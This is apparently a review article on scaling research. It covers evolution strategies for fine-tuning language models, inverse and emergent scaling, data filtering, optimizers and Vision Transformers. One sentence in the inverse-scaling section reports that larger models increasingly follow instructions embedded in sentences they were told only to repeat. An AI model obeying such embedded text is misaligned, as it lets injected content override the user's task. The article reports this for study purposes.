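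For language models the method looked hopeless. Backpropagation calculates how every weight should change, while each altered copy returns a single number. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out what this means for the update. If the scores change linearly with the weights, the useful part of the update, along the direction of fastest improvement, has an expected length of $\alpha$. The useless part, at right angles to it, has a typical length of

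$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the useless part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Making them equal would take about 7 billion copies.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30 copies anyway. They trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When both methods evaluated the same number of training examples, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. The smallest model reached 14.4% with evolution strategies, while reinforcement learning left it at 0.3%. If this holds up elsewhere, evolution strategies can sometimes help a model that is too weak to learn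 from its own answers.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

The useless part of the update would ruin the model if every direction mattered. In a pretrained model most directions seem to matter very little, and averaging reduces the damage from the rest. A simplified version of the model that Dailey and colleagues use shows how. Let $g$ be the slope of the score in the best direction, $K$ the total curvature over all directions, and $u_i$ the amount of copy $i$'s noise that lies in the best direction, which follows a standard normal distribution. Compared with the original model, the expected changes in score are approximately

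$$\text{copy } i:\ \ \sigma g u_i - \frac{\sigma^2 K}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{update}:\ \ \alpha g - \frac{\alpha^2 K}{2N}$$

Random vectors in a space this large all have almost the same length, so the curvature penalty is nearly the same for every copy and cancels out when the scores are compared. With typical settings ($\alpha = \sigma/2$ and $N = 30$), the update's penalty is 1/120 of a copy's. If a copy's penalty is $5\sigma g$, the best of 30 copies, which usually has a $u_i$ of about 2, ends up about $3\sigma g$ worse than the original, while the update ends up about $0.46\sigma g$ better.

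Dailey and colleagues observed this in practice. For most of training, all 30 altered copies of a 7-billion-parameter model scored below the original on Sudoku and Countdown puzzles, yet the original kept improving. With less noise, some copies beat the original, but training made much less progress. Following only the best copy worked less well than combining all of them. They found the same pattern in a 60,000-parameter image network that started from random weights, so the pattern does not require a huge model.

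The number of copies needed also depends on the score. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers an explanation for why earlier work needed only one pair of copies when the score was the model's loss, but seemed to need about 30 when answers were scored as right or wrong. Two copies often tie under right-or-wrong scoring, which provides no information. In that analysis, training stalls below a threshold population because almost no pair gives a usable signal.

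### Replications and forgetting

The claim that evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning has not held up consistently. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same implementation on two small models and four tasks. The reinforcement learning method GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points, but on Countdown with a Llama model it scored 37.6% to evolution strategies' 15.2%. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning or in the GRPO code could explain why their results differ from the original ones.

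Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) got results closer to the original claim in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each of four tasks separately and measured its accuracy.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
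| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

Both groups found side effects. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fell about 10% from its peak, and it kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown. When Hoy and colleagues trained one model on the four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But the model trained with evolution strategies scored higher than the one trained with GRPO on a test of following instructions.

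The useless part of the update probably causes the forgetting. It does little harm to the task being trained, but it accumulates like a random walk. Hoy and colleagues predict that after $T$ steps the weights will have moved a total distance of about $\alpha\sqrt{dT/N}$. With their settings, that is about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all the movement was random drift. With GRPO, the weights moved 1.0 and 1.8.

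*Hyper-ES* (2026) cites this drift in calling the direct method ineffective and unstable for language models. It instead searches only among combinations of directions already known to reduce the loss. The objection about drift is sound, but the accuracies in the table make it hard to call the direct method ineffective.

Other work has made the method faster. Giving each copy its own noise for a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 takes about 17 million random numbers. Sarkar and colleagues instead build the noise from two vectors, which takes about 8,000, and add up enough different copies that the combined update can still change the matrix in every direction. With large populations and models with billions of parameters, this made training about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance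 at a width of 4,096. They also halved the number of evaluations per direction. Over the same training time, their version did better in 11 of 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and never significantly worse.

Training from scratch with evolution strategies is much harder than adjusting a pretrained model. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model that uses only whole numbers, with populations of up to 1,048,576, and found that large populations were necessary. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a Transformer trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which developers don't normally use for Transformers. Neither is close to GPT-2's score of about 1 bit per character, although GPT-2 was tested on simpler text. Still, the experiment shows that evolution strategies can train a network that ordinary backpropagation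 would struggle with.

### What compute contributed

All three ideas came back in modified form, not as the original versions run on bigger computers. The 1991 mixture runs every expert during training, so it would save no computation at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM falls further behind the Transformer as compute grows. An evolution strategy with 30 copies and random starting weights can train a small image network, but Sarkar and colleagues' results suggest that it would make no progress training a language model.

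Mixture-of-experts comes closest to the simple story that compute brings back an idea, because its measured gain grows with the training budget. But it also needed sparse routing, balanced loads and enough memory to hold the idle experts. Recurrent layers needed a linear update, and the strongest reason to use them is that they make a model more efficient to run on long text, which can't be seen by comparing training loss per FLOP. Evolution strategies needed a pretrained model. Compute helped indirectly by making the pretraining possible, but someone who had tested the method on ever larger untrained networks would have had little reason to expect that 30 perturbed copies could improve a model with billions of parameters.

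## Why do some abilities fall, dip or jump as models grow?

A language model's loss falls smoothly as it grows, but its score on a particular task may not improve smoothly, or at all. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse. In U-shaped scaling, performance gets worse with size and then recovers. In threshold scaling, models do no better than guessing up to some size and then improve quickly. The effect of a technique can change with size in similar ways. In 2022, asking models to reason step by step made most small models less accurate and large ones much more accurate. A researcher who had tested the technique only on small models would have had good evidence for dropping it.

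### Tasks that larger models got wrong

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Of 99 submissions, 11 won the lowest prize, $5,000, and none met the criteria for the higher prizes, which went up to $100,000. The organisers tested the tasks on models trained with $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP, including private models that contestants could not tune their tasks against. Because contestants were searching for failures, the results show that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

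In Memo Trap, one of the winners, the model is told to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy". The quote begins "Absence makes the heart grow", and the model chooses between "heavy" and "fonder". Larger models have memorised the proverb more firmly and choose "fonder" more often, despite the instruction. Most model families got steadily worse at the task with size.

Another winner, NeQA, inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. For example, "A beagle is not a type of" has the options "dog" and "pigeon". Small models can't handle the format, so they guess. Larger ones connect beagles with dogs but miss the "not". Beyond about $10^{22}$ FLOP, many did worse than chance. McKenzie and colleagues call the easier question, without the "not", a distractor task.

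Simple arithmetic shows how a distractor can produce a dip. Suppose a model performs the true task on a fraction $t$ of the questions and the distractor on a fraction $d$, and guesses between two options on the rest. The distractor always gives the wrong answer, so

$$\text{accuracy} = t + \frac{1-t-d}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t-d}{2}$$

A model that can do neither task scores 50%. A more capable model that has learned only the distractor task, and applies it to half the questions, scores 25%. A still better model, with $t = 0.8$ and $d = 0.1$, scores 85%.

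### Some of the curves turned

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest model took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, roughly five times as much as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance on six tasks fell and then rose, making a U shape. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and on the remaining one, performance improved with each increase in size. The table gives accuracy on four tasks where guessing would score 50%.

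| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |

In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision. It first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad one lost. The final bet is either a bad one that won or a good one that lost. Middle-sized models judge it by the outcome, while the largest usually judges it by the odds. GPT-4 later answered all of these questions correctly.

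The other recoveries are less convincing. On NeQA and Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model still did worse than guessing and worse than the smallest PaLM model. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. An improvement that appears only at the largest of four sizes is weak evidence about how an even larger model would do.

An ability can also improve at first and then decline as models grow. In another contest task, models must repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Performance improved up to about $10^{21}$ FLOP, as models learned to copy, and then declined as they became better at following the instructions they were supposed to ignore.

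### Ten steps in a row

Threshold scaling can come from arithmetic alone. Suppose a task takes ten steps and any mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ then succeeds with probability $p^{10}$, which is 0.1% at 50% accuracy per step, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a long failure followed by a sudden success. The same arithmetic helps explain why reinforcement learning did nothing for weak models.

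*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of such jumps. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

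Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If errors are independent, a model with a loss of $\ell$ per token gets all $n$ tokens of an answer right with a probability of about $e^{-n\ell}$, which can rise sharply while $\ell$ falls smoothly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers turned the jump into a smooth improvement. Keeping the strict scoring but using many more test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.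 That percentage depends partly on how many tasks use those measures, so the arithmetic experiments are the stronger evidence.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved while accuracy was still close to chance. But they considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation, because multiple-choice tasks also show jumps and don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp threshold. If a model raises its probability for the right option from 10% to 45% and puts the rest on one wrong option, it still gets no credit.

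Later work found jumps that a smoother measure does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer. On two broad knowledge tests, this probability improved only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that no Transformer can solve without a minimum number of layers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models that differed only in their random seed fell into separate groups, even under a continuous measure, so a jump between two single runs may partly reflect their seeds. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not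 all. Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves allowed that some emergent abilities could be real.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a score of zero may hide progress, which matters to a researcher deciding whether to drop an idea. Suppose the old method gets 50% of steps right and the new one 60%. If a ten-step problem requires every step to be right, the methods solve 0.1% and 0.6% of such problems. On a test of 100 problems, there is about an even chance that both score zero. If the researcher instead marks 1,000 individual steps, she can expect about 500 correct from the old method and 600 from the new one, a difference far too large to be luck.

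Wei, Tay and colleagues are right that a model's failure at one scale is weak evidence that a larger model will fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that its left-to-right design might be the cause, but PaLM, which has the same design, beat chance at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's training compute. A smoother measure, such as loss, might have revealed earlier progress, but Wei, Tay and colleagues could not use loss to predict when accuracy would start to rise.

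### Techniques that hurt before they helped

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked solutions in the prompt so that the model would write out its own reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters, and most models below 10 billion did worse with the reasoning than without it. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and some never reached an answer.

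Smooth improvement can produce such a reversal. Suppose a problem takes five written steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves the problem in 17% of attempts, so writing out the steps hurts if the model could have guessed the answer directly 20% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 77% of attempts, probably far more often than by answering directly.

The model size at which reasoning starts to help also depends on the task. Wei, Kim and colleagues gave PaLM one solved example, with and without the reasoning behind it. In Redefine, one of the tasks, the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as setting π to 462.

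| Task and prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, answer only | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Memo Trap, with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Redefine, answer only | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Redefine, with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

Reasoning already helped at 8 billion parameters on Memo Trap, but on Redefine it clearly helped only the largest model. The smallest model scored 4.5%, so far below chance that it probably often failed to answer in the required form. The reasoning prompts required the model to write out its answer, while the other prompts were scored only by comparing the probabilities of the two options.

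Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, similarly went from hurting models to helping them as they grew. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets. It beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when tested on kinds of task it had not trained on, with no examples in the prompt. But Wei, Tay and colleagues report that the same training hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer ($7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP) and helped only from about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

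The effect of preference training on other abilities also reversed as models grew. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a severe "alignment tax" in small models, meaning that the training made them worse on a wide range of other tests. After this training, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on such tests when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. Askell, Bai and colleagues had already found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that simpler methods for making models helpful and honest brought greater benefits in larger models.

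The choice of measure can explain a jump from zero more easily than it can explain these reversals, because raising two methods' accuracies to the tenth power exaggerates the gap between them but never changes which is higher.

### Small models since 2022

The parameter counts in these results no longer work as thresholds. Even in 2022 they depended on the training recipe. Wei, Tay and colleagues cite a model with 11 billion parameters and a different architecture that did benefit from instruction tuning, and an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion that human raters preferred to much larger models. (The alignment tax appeared on benchmarks, so the raters' verdict doesn't contradict it.)

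Step-by-step reasoning now works in models far below 100 billion parameters. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on R1's solutions, and it scored about three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested three general-purpose models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and found that they became less accurate when the prompt allowed only a final answer. This is weaker evidence because the test used problems on which small models had done unusually well. Further training doesn't always reduce a small model's general knowledge. Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on four tasks, and it lost none, although its rewards didn't come from human preferences.

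A threshold in compute could still exist. By the $6ND$ rule, training a model with 3 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens takes about $10^{23}$ FLOP, as much compute as the 2022 models in which reasoning and instruction tuning began to help. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on well over twice as many tokens. Better data is the other obvious explanation, since a model trained on many worked solutions should be better at writing them. None of these experiments repeats the 2022 comparisons on a matched series of current models, so they don't show where the crossover is now, or whether compute or data moved it.

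### Scale or prompting?

Model size and the prompt both matter on the contest tasks. Adding one solved example to the prompt made all four of PaLM's remaining inverse trends flat or U-shaped. On NeQA, the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest with the original prompt. Adding reasoning to the solved example then raised the largest model's accuracy from 61.7% to 89.0%, while the smallest stayed at 53.7%. The better prompt revealed an ability that only the larger models had.

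*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues that attributes supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. Scale still matters under this explanation, since larger GPT-3 models gained more from examples in the prompt.

Hakim looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks, using 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Small models (up to 10 billion) beat large ones (at least 70 billion) on 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28 percentage points. Large models did better on 715. Hakim attributes the small models' advantage to wordiness in the large models, which wrote about 59% more text on the 115 problems and often made mistakes as a result. Prompts that required a brief answer raised large models' accuracy on these problems from about 40% to 66% and lowered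 small models' accuracy from 84% to 81%.

This probably overstates the effect of brevity. Hakim chose the problems because large models had failed on them, and if some of those failures were accidental, almost any new prompt would have raised the large models' scores and lowered the small models'. A reworded prompt without a length limit would have tested this, but the experiment compared only unrestricted, brief and answer-only responses. Large models overtook small ones on two of the five benchmarks, and those two contributed only 13 and 11 problems. Brevity did not narrow the gap on reading comprehension. Two of the four "large" models in this part of the study had fewer than 70 billion parameters. Prompting clearly accounts for some of the 7.7%, but the experiment can't show how much.

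Longer reasoning can also hurt a model whose size stays the same. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer before answering. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out this effect, so the results don't show how often it occurs in normal use. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far more accurate at mathematics as its responses grew longer, so the effect of longer reasoning can depend on the task.

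## When does a training choice that helps small models stop helping large ones?

Step-by-step prompts hurt small models before they helped large ones, but some training choices help small models more than large ones. Discarding most web text improves a small model but can leave a large one short of data. The advantages of a better training algorithm, or of assumptions about images built into a network, may also shrink as models grow. Whether filtering data helps depends on how much compute is available relative to the supply of text or images, so there is no fixed amount of compute at which a filter stops helping.

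### Filtering images and captions

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. One popular filter uses an existing model to score how well each caption fits its image, then keeps the top 10% of pairs. Over 128 million training samples, this filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. The benefit shrank with longer training, and after about 450 million samples the model trained on unfiltered data was more accurate.

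The best filtering strictness also depended on the training budget. With a budget of 32 million samples, keeping only the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. With 640 million samples, the order reversed.

Repetition explains the reversal. The filtered set has only 12.8 million pairs, so by 450 million samples the model had seen each one about 35 times. Goyal and colleagues start from a scaling law in which error falls as $n^b$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $b$ is negative, and assume that a pair's contribution to $b$ decays each time the model sees it:

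$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $k$ is the number of earlier viewings and $\tau$ is a half-life. Suppose the half-life is two viewings and a good pair starts out twice as useful as a mediocre one. By the third viewing, the good pair is only as useful as a mediocre pair the model has never seen, and by the fifth it is half as useful as that unseen pair.

In this experiment, more compute meant training the same small network for longer on the same pool. A larger pool would postpone the reversal. Goyal and colleagues warn that with ten times as many pairs, the reversal might come much later than 40 passes, because CLIP training compares pairs with one another and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size.

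### Training on everything

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which filter is best for language models if compute is unlimited. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
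| Repetition | documents that don't repeat themselves much | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | documents that pass all of the above and similar tests | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb without duplicates or text that a classifier rates as poor | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of several sizes on each version for different lengths of time and measured the loss on three cleaner collections of text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on text from the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes through the data. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions after enough passes, and it did so earlier in larger models. The lowest loss,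 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. As compute increased, the unfiltered sample went from the worst of the six datasets to the best. This is surprising because one of the test collections was entirely English, and the English filter had rejected more than 70% of the sample.

Having only 14 million tokens may have put DCLM-Baseline at a disadvantage, because a model with a billion parameters soon exhausts them. Mohri and colleagues therefore increased it to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered sample still performed better with a large enough model and enough training.

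*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the result from Mohri and colleagues, but both can be right because the two experiments limited compute differently. Fang and colleagues found that up to ten passes over heavily filtered text can beat one pass over a collection ten times as large, and argued that filtering remains important as models scale. Ten passes over the small collection take as much compute as one pass over the large one, so they were comparing ways to use a fixed compute budget. Mohri and colleagues trained on each dataset for as long as that improved the model.

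### Why junk stops hurting

Running out of good text explains why a filter loses its advantage, but not why bad text does so little harm. Mohri and colleagues tested the effect of bad text by adding either random strings drawn from 10,000 made-up words or extra web documents with their words shuffled. The 15-million-parameter model did worse with either kind. In larger models, the damage from random strings mostly disappeared, and shuffled documents became useful. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model had a lower loss with shuffled text added than with the original sample alone, at every amount tested except the largest, which was eight times the size of the sample. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" destroys the grammar, but "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

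Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process junk in parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest. They prove a version of this for a linear model that can represent only $r$ independent patterns. If the data contain patterns of strength $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$, the lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

Suppose the training data contains two useful patterns, with strengths 3 and 1, and a junk pattern with strength 2. A model with room for two patterns learns the strongest two, so it learns the junk instead of the weaker useful pattern. Filtering out the junk would let it learn both useful patterns. A model with room for three learns both even without filtering, so filtering doesn't help it.

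The argument assumes that the model can tell junk from good text. A page stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen looks reliable, and a larger model would learn the error. Mohri and colleagues expect such pages to do harm but think they are fairly rare. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and used GPT-5 mini to judge them. In every subject, documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

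### A crossover near $10^{30}$ FLOP

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny, and the crossover comes later as the pool grows. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over that sample to beat the RefinedWeb filter, three passes over 2 billion tokens, and ten over 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger therefore required about 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model reached the crossover on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

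Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, and both put the crossover near $10^{30}$ FLOP. The first assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, which by the $6ND$ rule implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for some 40 passes over the pool. The second assumed four passes, which implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

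That is 2,000 times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 in 2025. Mohri and colleagues still used that figure in 2026 as the best estimate for the largest training runs. If compute budgets grew fivefold a year, they would reach the higher level in a little under five years. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast, in which training runs reach $10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030.

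For now, filtering makes sense. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3-Base, so a developer can train on filtered text without repeating any of it. The advice to filter could become wrong within a decade, but the date is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size and applies only to RefinedWeb. The experiments also used dense models and web text from before 2023, and Mohri and colleagues note that synthetic text could push the crossover further away. Developers could also loosen their filters gradually, long before dropping them, as the results on image captions suggest.

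Other ways of cleaning text also change rank with scale. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl and found that the fitted loss curves often cross. Filtering and rewriting changed the scaling exponents as well as the coefficients. The exact crossing points are less reliable, because they shift with any error in the estimated irreducible loss. For five of the filtered datasets, that estimate was between 0.05 and 0.50, far below the published estimates of 1.68 to 2.01 for web text.

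### How often to repeat good text

A developer with a small amount of valuable text also has to decide how many times to repeat it. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models on a mix of 80% repeated text from a 100-million-token set and 20% ordinary web text. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes than with 24, but a model with 80 million parameters did better with 24, where its loss was 0.139 lower.

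The reversal was clearer on Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text. Sixteen passes did better than eight at 50 million parameters, but eight did better at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, sixteen passes took twice as much training as eight and gave a loss about 0.5 higher in two separate experiments.

Wang and Kanamori describe the loss after $r$ passes with two opposing terms:

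$$L_N(r) = A_N + \frac{B}{\sqrt{r}} + P N r$$

The middle term is the benefit of more training, and the last is the harm from repetition, which grows with model size $N$. The best number of passes is then proportional to $N^{-2/3}$, so a model eight times as large should be trained for a quarter as many passes. The formula exaggerates the effect. When fitted to small models, it predicted that four passes would be best for the 520-million-parameter model, but eight were better. Whether the best number falls or rises with size may also depend on the set-up. Wang and Kanamori cite a concurrent study that kept tokens per parameter fixed and found that the best number of passes rose slightly with size. Their own method uses small-model results only to shortlist three settings to try on the larger model.

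This is consistent with the results on filtering. If a large model learns what it can from a small, clean dataset in fewer passes, it will benefit sooner from lower-quality text it hasn't seen.

### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The standard choice for language models is AdamW, a version of Adam. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$, and moves the parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on a whole matrix of weights. It splits the averaged gradient into independent directions, $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ contains their strengths (the singular values), and uses approximately $UV^{\top}$ as the update. Two directions with strengths of 10 and 0.1 both get a strength of about 1, so the weak one contributes about as much to the update as the strong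 one.

Researchers have claimed that several new optimizers train models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them with AdamW and found that much of the claimed speedup came from a badly tuned baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. At that size, well-tuned AdamW needed 1.4 times as many tokens as the best optimizers, which included Muon and a related method called SOAP. At 1.2 billion parameters, it needed only 1.1 times as many. The best optimizers also do up to about 10% more calculation per step in good implementations, so they might save no running time at the larger size.

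If that decline continued at the same rate, the gain would disappear at around 3 billion parameters. But Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, with a variant of Muon, and DeepSeek used Muon for its V4 model. These choices suggest that Muon is no worse than AdamW at that size, though they don't show how large any gain is.

The decline in Muon's lead over AdamW may be a tuning problem. Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly for good settings on models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to 1.2 billion. If the extrapolated settings suited AdamW better than Muon, that alone would have shrunk Muon's lead. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady gain of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and weight decay (which pulls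 the weights towards zero) follow rules based on the network's width. Nobody has settled whether tuning explains the decline, since the two experiments differ in other ways too.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) studied a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. On data with statistics like those of language, their stand-in for Muon had a scaling exponent of 0.31, and their stand-in for AdamW had 0.16. These exponents imply that Muon's gain over AdamW grows with size, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues measured. Ramani and Jain say their framework can't yet explain the shrinkage, and suggest that it may come from feature learning, which their model leaves out.

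Another possible cause is the approximation that Muon uses to equalise the directions. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) finds that the singular values of the averaged gradients get smaller as models grow, and very small ones are harder to bring up to 1. DeepSeek-V4 uses a more accurate approximation. But the simpler one appears to stay accurate enough for most layers of much larger models, so the approximation's error could explain only part of a decline.

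*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) offers an explanation based on training time. Muon's updates don't shrink as the gradient does, so it moves fast early on but tends to overshoot near a solution. The paper suggests switching to AdamW late in training. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that SOAP and another optimizer overtook Muon when models trained on eight times the usual amount of text. However, *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that Muon's gain over AdamW stayed between 1.4 and 1.7 across most training lengths.

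In *Survey of Optimizers*, Xu (2026) argues that such results conflict because each depends on the test conditions, including model size, training length, tuning and batch size (how many tokens the model processes before each update). An optimizer that averages gradients over ten steps covers one million tokens if each batch has 100,000, and four million if each has 400,000. A rival benchmark ranked two other optimizers above Muon, and Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to that benchmark's smaller batches. Each group's batch size suited its hardware. Xu concludes that no optimizer is a better choice than AdamW in every setting.

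### Convolution and Vision Transformers

Convolutional networks have an inductive bias that suits photographs, since they detect the same local features everywhere in an image. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google removed most of this bias in their Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches, often 16 pixels square, and processes them like the tokens of a sentence. The model therefore has to learn from data how the patches relate.

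The Vision Transformer did worse than convolutional networks when pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better when pretrained on Google's private collection of about 300 million. Its largest version reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for a large convolutional network that took about four times as much compute to pretrain. A hybrid with a convolutional first stage did better than the pure Transformer at small compute budgets, but the difference disappeared in larger models.

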